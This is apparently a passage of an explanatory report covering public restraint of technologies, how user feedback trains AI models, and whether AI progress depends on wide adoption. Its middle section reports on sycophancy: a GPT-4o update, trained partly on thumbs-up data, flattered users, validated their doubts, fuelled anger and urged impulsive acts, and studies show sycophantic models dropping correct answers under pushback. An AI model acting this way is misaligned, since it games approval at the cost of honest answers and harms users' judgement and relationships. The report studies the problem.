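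Heninger's last case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. In an ordinary late-stage trial, they give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. A challenge trial needs fewer people and takes about two months. During the covid pandemic, a campaign found 38,000 people willing to take part in such trials. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that they could have made vaccines available two months sooner, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives, or only 20,000 lives by Heninger's second method of calculation.

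The objections came from medical ethics and had a long history. Between 1954 and 1971, for instance, researchers gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. Concern over such studies led Congress to pass the National Research Act of 1974, which created review boards that could refuse an experiment. A board can expect public disgrace if it approves a fatal trial, but it gets little credit when research succeeds. Boards have still approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases, but researchers ran one for covid only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

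The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020. But Heninger also says that preparation would realistically take at least eight months. If it had begun in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, preparation would have finished in September and the trial in November, about when the ordinary trials reported results. A challenge trial would then have saved almost no time. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study with a more favourable estimate, that a challenge trial would have saved one to eight months.

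It is also unclear whether any company was strongly tempted. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions of dollars more from an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and the firms might have sold the same doses later. He considers this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that people in the three cases resisted a strong temptation.

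### Genes in the field and in the laboratory

Companies had a clearer commercial incentive to pursue genetically modified (GM) crops. According to the forum essay *Go Mobilize*, by the researcher who also wrote the essay on activism, worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Environmental groups had questioned the crops since the 1980s with little effect on the European public. Then, in March 1996, GM crops arrived in Europe during the alarm over mad cow disease, and news of Dolly, the cloned sheep, broke the following February. Neither had any logical connection with GM food, yet opposition to it rose between 1996 and 1999 from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

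Opponents of GM food worked through both supermarkets and national governments. Campaigners pressed supermarkets, and between March 1998 and the spring of 1999 all the major chains removed GM ingredients from their products. National governments, some of which included Green parties, banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any more, which began a de facto moratorium that lasted several years. Shoppers had little to lose, because GM food was only slightly cheaper and offered them no other obvious advantage.

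New approvals eventually resumed, but in 2018 European farmers still grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The public reaction had a large and lasting effect on what European farmers grew, but companies still developed the seeds and sold them elsewhere.

Recombinant DNA is a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 nobody could reliably estimate its value, but biologists could already imagine bacteria that made human proteins such as insulin. Some researchers using the technique also worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. That July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, and researchers widely complied.

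About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care. Riskier ones needed sealed facilities, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into conditions for its grants.

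In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT. After a panel of residents examined the evidence, the council let the experiments proceed the following year under local safety rules. Meanwhile, the biotechnology industry was forming. Investors and scientists founded Genentech in 1976, its researchers and their partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules as the research continued without an accident.

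The scientists' pause lasted about seven months. It probably did the field little harm, and it gave researchers time to agree on rules that many could accept. Critics have pointed out that the organisers confined the meeting to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, so the people doing the research also decided which objections to consider.

### Stopped, delayed, moved or reshaped

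Public reaction can stop a technology, delay it, move it elsewhere, or change it into a form that people keep using. The effect often looks different in the place where people objected than in the world as a whole.

| Case | Where people objected | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Stopped in Italy and Germany; new building nearly stopped in the United States | Delayed, and partly moved |
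| Geoengineering | Outdoor tests stopped in Britain and Sweden | Delayed so far |
| Challenge trials for covid | Delayed until regulators had approved vaccines | Delayed |
| GM crops | Nearly stopped in Europe | Moved |
| Recombinant DNA | Delayed by months, then reshaped | Reshaped |

No case in the table is a permanent worldwide stop. Italy, for example, imports electricity from its neighbours' reactors. The strict standard for redirecting a technology requires that the work neither move elsewhere nor resume. Geoengineering comes closest to meeting it, but its opponents have not yet faced a government that badly wants the technology. Still, several of the delays are long enough to ruin a forecast. Someone in 1970 who assumed the cost of American reactors would keep falling until 2000 would have been badly wrong.

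Korzekwa concludes from the three AI Impacts cases that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. He adds that these norms are usually local, as the difference between France and Italy suggests. Opposition to geoengineering research has spread further than opposition to reactors, perhaps because scientific communities cross borders.

### What the lists leave out

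*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by Matthijs Maas, who researches AI law and governance, describes technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for some 250 years. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. Maas has put the full list at "about 160 candidate cases", many of which need further study.

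A list of this kind cannot show how often restraint succeeds. A list of 50 successes would look the same whether people had protested against 100 technologies or 1,000, but the success rate would be 50% in the first case and 5% in the second. The same problem affects any argument from a few chosen precedents, such as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's comparisons of AI with human cloning and chemical weapons.

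Public resistance has often failed to stop a technology. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, and the mills mechanised anyway. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, takes the determinist view in *The Coming Wave* that resistance eventually gives way. As *Efficacy of AI Activism* summarises him, the Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan shut out the world for almost 300 years, but both eventually gave in. *Efficacy of AI Activism* replies that even a short delay could matter for AI. That may be true, but it doesn't show that most protests achieve even a short delay, and neither list includes the protests that achieved nothing.

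Many of the abandoned technologies were also poor investments. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which faced high costs as well as safety fears. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine, but the limited range of electric cars' batteries seems at least as good an explanation. If a technology would have failed commercially anyway, its disappearance is weak evidence of the power of public opinion.

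Maas points out an opposite error. People remember the weapons that governments built and forget those that were only planned. When a government gives up a technology because of its risks, later observers may assume that it never would have worked. The lists could therefore undercount successes. This makes the success rate more uncertain, but it does not show that the rate is high.

A better approach is to estimate how much protests changed the odds of each outcome. *Efficacy of AI Activism* does this, based on a few hours' research per case. It estimates that protests raised the chance that SCoPEx would be cancelled by 30–60 percentage points, of Europe's GM moratorium by 30–50 points, and of Germany's nuclear exit by 10–30 points. A reader objected that the first version treated each outcome as certain once people had protested, and the author agreed and revised the essay. If an outcome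 had a 40% chance without protests and 60% with them, the original method would have put the protests' effect at 60 points instead of 20. The estimates are still personal judgements by someone who has joined AI protests, but they at least allow that some of these events might have happened anyway.

### How AI compares

AI shares some features with technologies that people managed to restrain. Frontier models are trained in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, so opponents have physical sites to object to, and some already campaign against them. The handful of firms that develop these models depend on very few makers of advanced chips, so a government that controls those suppliers could restrict many developers at once. For this reason, *Go Mobilize* considers a pause imposed by the United States alone the scenario for which GM crops are most instructive.

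The comparison with nuclear power has limits, though. An inspector can recognise a reactor early in its construction, but Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. A local refusal may also do less to restrict AI, because a firm can train a model in one country and sell access to it in another, whereas a reactor must be close enough to connect to its customers' power grid.

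Maas judges that several conditions that made restraint easier in the past are absent or weaker in AI. These conditions, described in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken*, include long development programmes with no profitable product along the way, control of the technology by a single institution, and public aversion. AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next, and many competing firms and universities have the necessary expertise. The taboo that held back geoengineering applied to a few papers a year, whereas a great many people have built careers on AI research.

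AI users also have more to lose than consumers of GM food did. A European shopper who avoided modified soya gave up almost nothing, whereas a programmer who relies on a chatbot would notice its absence the same day. A ban on training more powerful models would let her keep the one she has, so campaigners may find it easier to win support for limiting future systems than for withdrawing current ones. But many governments believe that falling behind in AI would leave them militarily weaker, which they did not generally believe about GM crops.

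With both recombinant DNA and AI, the people who asked for a pause were among those who understood the technology best. But Berg and his colleagues worked mainly in universities, on public grants, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed. They could stop for seven months without losing customers or answering to investors. The leading AI developers would have to consider customers, investors, and competitors who might carry on.

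## How does use of an AI system change its next version?

Users can influence an AI model more directly than airlines influenced the jet, because a developer can train the model on their reactions. Someone who presses the thumbs-down button under an answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gives the company data about how the next version should behave. One press has almost no effect, but many together can change how the model responds. In April 2025, such feedback probably contributed to a version so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

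### From a click to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains it on good answers written by people or existing models, and after that uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

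People cannot rate every answer that a model writes during training. Developers therefore commonly train a second program, a reward model, to predict what people would think. The usual data are comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, turns these choices into scores. If answers A and B have scores *r*A and *r*B, the probability that a person prefers A is

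P(A preferred to B) = e^(*r*A) / (e^(*r*A) + e^(*r*B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. If 73 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, A's score is about 1 point higher. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make people's actual choices as probable as possible, and can then use it to score answers that nobody has rated. A developer can also train a program to predict whether a single answer will get a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

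The developer must also decide how much each signal counts. In a made-up example, an accurate answer scores 2.0 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 1.7 and 0.6. The total is quality plus *w* times approval, where *w* is the weight on approval.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | Accurate |
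| 1 | 2.4 | 2.3 | Accurate |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | Tie |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores 0.3 points lower on quality but gains 0.2*w* on approval, where *w* is the weight given to approval, so it has the higher total once *w* exceeds 1.5. Near that point, a small change in *w* can change the model's behaviour a lot. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour, which makes the change more gradual. Under a standard form of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(*d*/*β*), where *d* is the difference between their totals and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the old model gave both answers equally often and *β* is 0.05, the new model flatters 12% of the time when *w* is 1 and 88% of the time when *w* is 2.

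Before releasing a new model, OpenAI tests it on stored questions, checks its safety and asks experienced staff to talk to it. It also runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and looking at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. User approval therefore influences both the model's training and the decision to release it. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the A/B test is a poor check on flattery.

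### The update of April 2025

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users, flatters them or affirms their views even when it should not. OpenAI had discussed this risk in GPT-4o, a model it launched in ChatGPT in May 2024, but its release process had no test for it. The April 2025 update made the problem much worse. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

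The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the illustration above, if *w* stays at 1 but quality counts for only 60% as much as before, the flattering answer likewise scores higher, with 1.62 against 1.60 for the accurate one.

Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But the stored tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI chose to release the update despite the testers' concerns.

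The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that the model had a fault that the A/B test had missed. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's statement that it overrode its own testers is credible, because a company has little reason to invent that. But OpenAI called its overall explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes from that of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It later promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when A/B test results look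 good.

### Do users prefer flattery?

Experiments suggest that many people prefer a model that sides with them, at least while they are talking to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their past with an AI model, randomly assigning each person a model that endorsed the user's actions or one that did not. People rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A further 804 people who read about invented quarrels reacted the same way.

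In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people each hold short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which model they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model more often praised its objective advice.

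More flattery does not always win more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model, ranging from "objective" to strongly sycophantic and including an ordinary version with no special instructions. They repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The objective version ended with 81.9% of answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. In a separate task, 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the objective version at 3.76 out of 5 and the ordinary version at 4.41, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

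If that result holds, training on approval would lead developers away from blunt models, but only until their models agreed with users about as often as ordinary models already do. The ordinary version took the user's side in 72–80% of answers on three tests where a neutral model would do so half the time. However, the study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed a small further gain from flattery.

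It is also unclear how much of people's dislike of the objective version was due to its tone, which its instructions may have changed along with its willingness to disagree. If tone was the problem, a developer could train a model to disagree more kindly and lose little approval. But tone is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Ibrahim and colleagues gave all three of their models identical instructions on tone and style, and most people still preferred the one that took their side.

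### When a ranking helps choose the model

Developers also learn from votes on public websites. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models from these votes. On its scale, a model that leads another by 400 points should win ten votes for every one it loses. A developer near the end of a project often has several versions that are good at different things, and may release one because it has a clear lead in the ranking.

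*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested several unreleased versions and were free to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Each score contains some luck, so the best of 27 is likely to be too high. To show the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

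LMArena, which operates the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only its best score is taking advantage of this noise. LMArena's better argument is that the effect is small. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and less as new votes come in. A lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. Singh and colleagues' simulations show much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent (about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, about 50 from 20 in another) and depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which develops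 competing models, and LMArena needs developers to keep submitting theirs.

Real differences between versions probably matter more than luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. A developer who picks the higher-scoring version is selecting for what voters like after reading a couple of answers. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Training on the site's data may add to the effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. An AI judge marked that test, so the gain might have been smaller with human voters.

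There is good evidence that developers could use Arena's ranking to choose which version to release, but little evidence of how often they did. In Meta's case, the ranking may have affected only the version that Meta entered. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick model reached second place, possibly because Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one available to users. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still allows developers to test several versions privately. The site now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release. It also removes a model it listed early if the public version differs.

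### The removal of GPT-4o

Users can also complain or leave. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, attributes the backlash to GPT-5's colder manner. Some users announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Altman, the chief executive, admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's traits, as TechRadar's *So many ChatGPT users have said they're missing the older GPT-4o model* reports. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future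 removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It said that feedback from the model's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

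Supporters protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimates that the 0.1% of users who chose GPT-4o could be about 100,000 people. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

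The first protest therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months and influenced the style of its successors. It did not make OpenAI withdraw GPT-5, and there is no sign that it slowed the company's research.

In April many users complained that GPT-4o was too flattering, and in August users complained that its replacement was too cold. These complaints are compatible, because the GPT-4o that people missed was not the failed April version, and a model can be warm without agreeing with everything. Different people may also have complained each time. If so, a developer that relies on average approval scores could choose a model that neither group likes much.

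### What users wrote

Written complaints contain reasons, unlike thumbs and votes. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied 137,154 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. They used software to find recurring topics, had an AI model label each post, and checked whether the trend in any topic changed around the dates of twelve major releases. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about attachment to it both became steadily more common after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. Mental health featured in 14% of users' stories about ChatGPT's positive effects before that release and 41% afterwards.

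In the week after GPT-5 replaced the older models, 1,332 posts complained about the change. At least 30.5% of them involved emotional support or attachment, although OpenAI's researchers had classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social and emotional matters. Anyone judging only by how often people used ChatGPT this way would have expected a much smaller protest.

Dai and colleagues also designed a monitor that raises an alert when a topic becomes clearly more common. When they ran it on the old posts in date order, it flagged the growth in therapy posts on 29 October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update. This result benefits from hindsight, since the researchers already knew that therapy would matter. Posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and that might not have seemed important to anyone. The monitor would never have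 flagged therapy if it had used the topics that the software learned from the forum's first 16 weeks.

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o had already discussed emotional reliance in August 2024, so an alert in October might not have changed the company's decisions. The forum is also a poor sample of ChatGPT's users, because Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. People mostly post about what seems new or upsetting, so a topic can grow more on the forum than in actual use of ChatGPT.

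### Whose approval, and when?

Thumbs, votes and A/B tests mostly measure how current users feel about an answer soon after they read it, which can differ from its later effect on them. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model at all, for three weeks. After each conversation, users of the sycophantic model felt more understood and found it more helpful than users of the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions over the three weeks, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. A thumbs-up button would have recorded only the benefit, though the difference in satisfaction was small and they spent no less time with other people.

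OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, that it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with model habits that people like at first but find irritating when repeated. It may not help when people stay satisfied with something that is bad for them. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the model that left them less willing to make peace, so a developer that counted return visits would have rewarded that model. To find out whether users benefit, a developer has to ask about their lives outside the chat and compare their answers with those of people who used a different model. OpenAI released major updates to GPT-4o about every two months, which would have left enough time for a three-week trial but not for detecting harm that takes a year to appear.

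Approval data also leave out people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 users like its manner, and 30 of the other 40 leave. Approval rises from 60% to 86% although the chatbot hasn't changed, and the next round of training will reflect the tastes of those who stayed.

People affected by someone else's conversation with a chatbot cannot rate it. One example is a friend who doesn't get an apology because the chatbot took the user's side. Parents who want limits on AI companions can't rate those conversations either, so they have to take their case to legislators.

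## Must AI be widely used before it can improve?

Ratings and complaints mostly changed ChatGPT's manner, but Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy slowly, think AI as a whole depends on feedback from users to improve. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that developers can make AI only a little more useful before they have to wait for people to put the latest version to work. This is similar to Rosenberg's idea of learning by using. If they are right, slow public adoption also slows AI's development.

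### Why each round might wait for the last

The argument starts with benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job does not consist of answering exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary by the software engineer Steve Newman in Second Thoughts, quotes the essay's general rule that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. A developer that looks only at test scores will overestimate its model and won't know what to fix.

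A model may also be able to do a task but fail too often to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and in February 2026 they published a paper that tries to quantify it. The gap matters most for agents, AI systems that take a series of actions on their own. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding sellers to checking the delivery. Any step can fail because of something outside the model, such as an out-of-date stock list. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). To complete 90% of purchases, the agent would need each step to succeed more than 98% of the time. These figures assume that the agent never retries a failed step, so they overstate the problem.

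Much of the information a model would need is not on the internet. Companies keep some of it secret, and their employees have never written down much of the rest, such as which customer expects a phone call before a price rise. When nobody knows the answer yet, someone has to run an experiment. A better model cannot make the patients in a drug trial recover sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that societies will, or should, let developers rapidly increase the number of experiments on people.

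Developers have to turn each advance into a product and wait for people to use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan concludes that "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". He means innovation in products, so a jump in a model's test scores does not by itself refute him.

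The essay's best example is a program that the American software company Epic sold to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the program when researchers at the University of Michigan published that result in 2021. People had learned little from the program's wide use until someone compared its warnings with patients' records, and one hospital system had enough patients for that comparison.

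### Cars and chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. According to Newman, it became better than any human in history after three hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. A safer car can drive in more realistic conditions, and the better data from those drives makes it safer still. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this loop took more than two decades.

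AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, could play a game using almost no resources, and always received the correct result. Roads, by contrast, are full of things that engineers have not thought to simulate. Newman mentions driverless Waymo cars that gathered in a parking lot at night and honked at one another, annoying the neighbours.

Lack of data explains only part of the two decades. Computers could not reliably recognise objects in images until the 2010s, and the methods that made this possible came largely from research outside the car industry. Developers also collected much of their data with test fleets, before the public could buy a ride. The cars had to be driven on real roads, but it is less clear that many people had to use them.

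The number of users matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a car has a fatal fault that appears once in 100 million miles, which is roughly how often Americans die on the road. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would encounter the fault about once a decade. A commercial fleet of 10,000 cars driving the same distance each would encounter it about ten times a year. Developers can find common faults in a small trial, but they need far more driving to find rare ones or to show that they have fixed them.

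### Laboratories as their own first users

Mathematics and programming are more like chess. Software can check every step of a formal proof, and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Developers can use these checks in reinforcement learning instead of human ratings, so this kind of training needs no users.

AI companies also employ many programmers, who can try a new coding model before anyone else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff first copied short pieces of code from chatbots and later let agents write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic says its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduces an OpenAI chart of how much the company's researchers spend on coding agents. The median rose from almost nothing in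 February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were relying on the model before the public could try it.

*Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take a person only a few hours. Models can increasingly do tasks of this length. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For the best models, this rose from about 6 hours in 2025 to about 12 in early 2026. But METR's tasks are mostly software problems with automatic scoring, so these results are weak evidence about other work.

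The companies' own figures are harder to interpret. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's report on one model gives a self-reported productivity gain of about four times, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code are probably the worst of these measures, because a model may write ten lines where an engineer would write three, and someone still has to decide what is worth building. Anthropic also sells the tool it is reporting on. Even the lowest estimate would mean that the laboratories benefit considerably from using their own models.

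### Can the internal loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI could speed up AI research so much that progress would keep accelerating even if laboratories stopped adding staff and chips. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They also use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same capabilities with half the compute.

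The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. If that relationship holds, research effort must double for each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at the same speed. On the paper's figures, a doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The paper estimates that each point has raised research productivity by around 9% since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points raise it by nearly 50%. AI therefore supplies only about half of the extra effort, and the laboratory has to supply the rest with more people and chips. If each point raised productivity by 15%, AI would supply all of the extra effort.

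In the formula for reinforcing loops, *g* is about 0.6. A loop of that strength increases the benefit of new staff and chips but cannot replace them.

The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the loop seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This might suggest that the loop is close to sustaining itself, but it could also mean that research effort is now growing much faster than the paper assumes. If effort grew fivefold a year while efficiency still only tripled, the threshold would rise from 15% to about 23%.

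Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall, because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model involves two jobs that each take 50 hours, and AI can speed up only one. Making that job ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but making it a thousand times faster would only cut the total to just over 50.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some evidence of this. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version of the program and up to $10,000 of compute. So far, agents have made only small contributions. A lack of users cannot explain this, because anyone can time the program. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham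 and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples, an image taken from the common complaint that AI finds only the low-hanging fruit.

None of this rules out rapid acceleration. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors review the possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and experiments, and say the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming.

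### Does the skill carry over?

Newman compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a laboratory develops superhuman AI in relative isolation. Much of the disagreement between the two depends on whether skill in coding and other checkable work carries over to everything else. A model that has learned to plan a large program and correct its own mistakes may have learned to do the same in other work, and might then need little practice before it could help run a hospital. If the skill does not carry over, models could improve greatly at coding and still have to learn most other jobs by doing them.

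Cunningham and colleagues allow for both outcomes by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help the wider economy. Narrow capabilities can accelerate even if broad ones do not. The paper's 15% threshold relies on an index built from benchmarks, so AI could pass it while broad capabilities lag behind.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI's abilities in most other work will lag behind its programming. The internet contains vast amounts of actual code, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. A model can read many accounts of how to raise money for a company without seeing the thousands of choices someone made while doing it. Learning more from each example won't solve this problem, because the examples are missing. Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because nobody knows what customers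 will prefer until they choose. He points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding benchmark, so automatic scores can mislead even in programming.

Reed's most practical evidence is that AI companies buy training exercises that each target one weakness. Mechanize, which sells such exercises, describes an engineer spending a week on a single failure. Companies would have less reason to buy these exercises if skill carried over easily from one task to another. But they might also buy them because customers want a particular improvement now, even if a later model would have gained it without them.

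The obvious objection is that people start new jobs without practice and learn as they go. An AI that learned as quickly on the job would need some time in each workplace, but developers would not have to wait for millions of people to use it. Reed answers that a laboratory could not develop such an AI without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That is plausible, but it does not show how many problems would be enough or why the laboratory could not buy them.

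*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, argues that events have already disproved parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They had written that software products would still need a lot of hand-written code, but some companies now write very little by hand. The essay also cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins with about 90% accuracy, in a field where people had stalled at about 40%. AlphaFold learned without many users, from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. It shows that good records can replace public use, but we can learn little from it about whether coding skill carries over to medicine.

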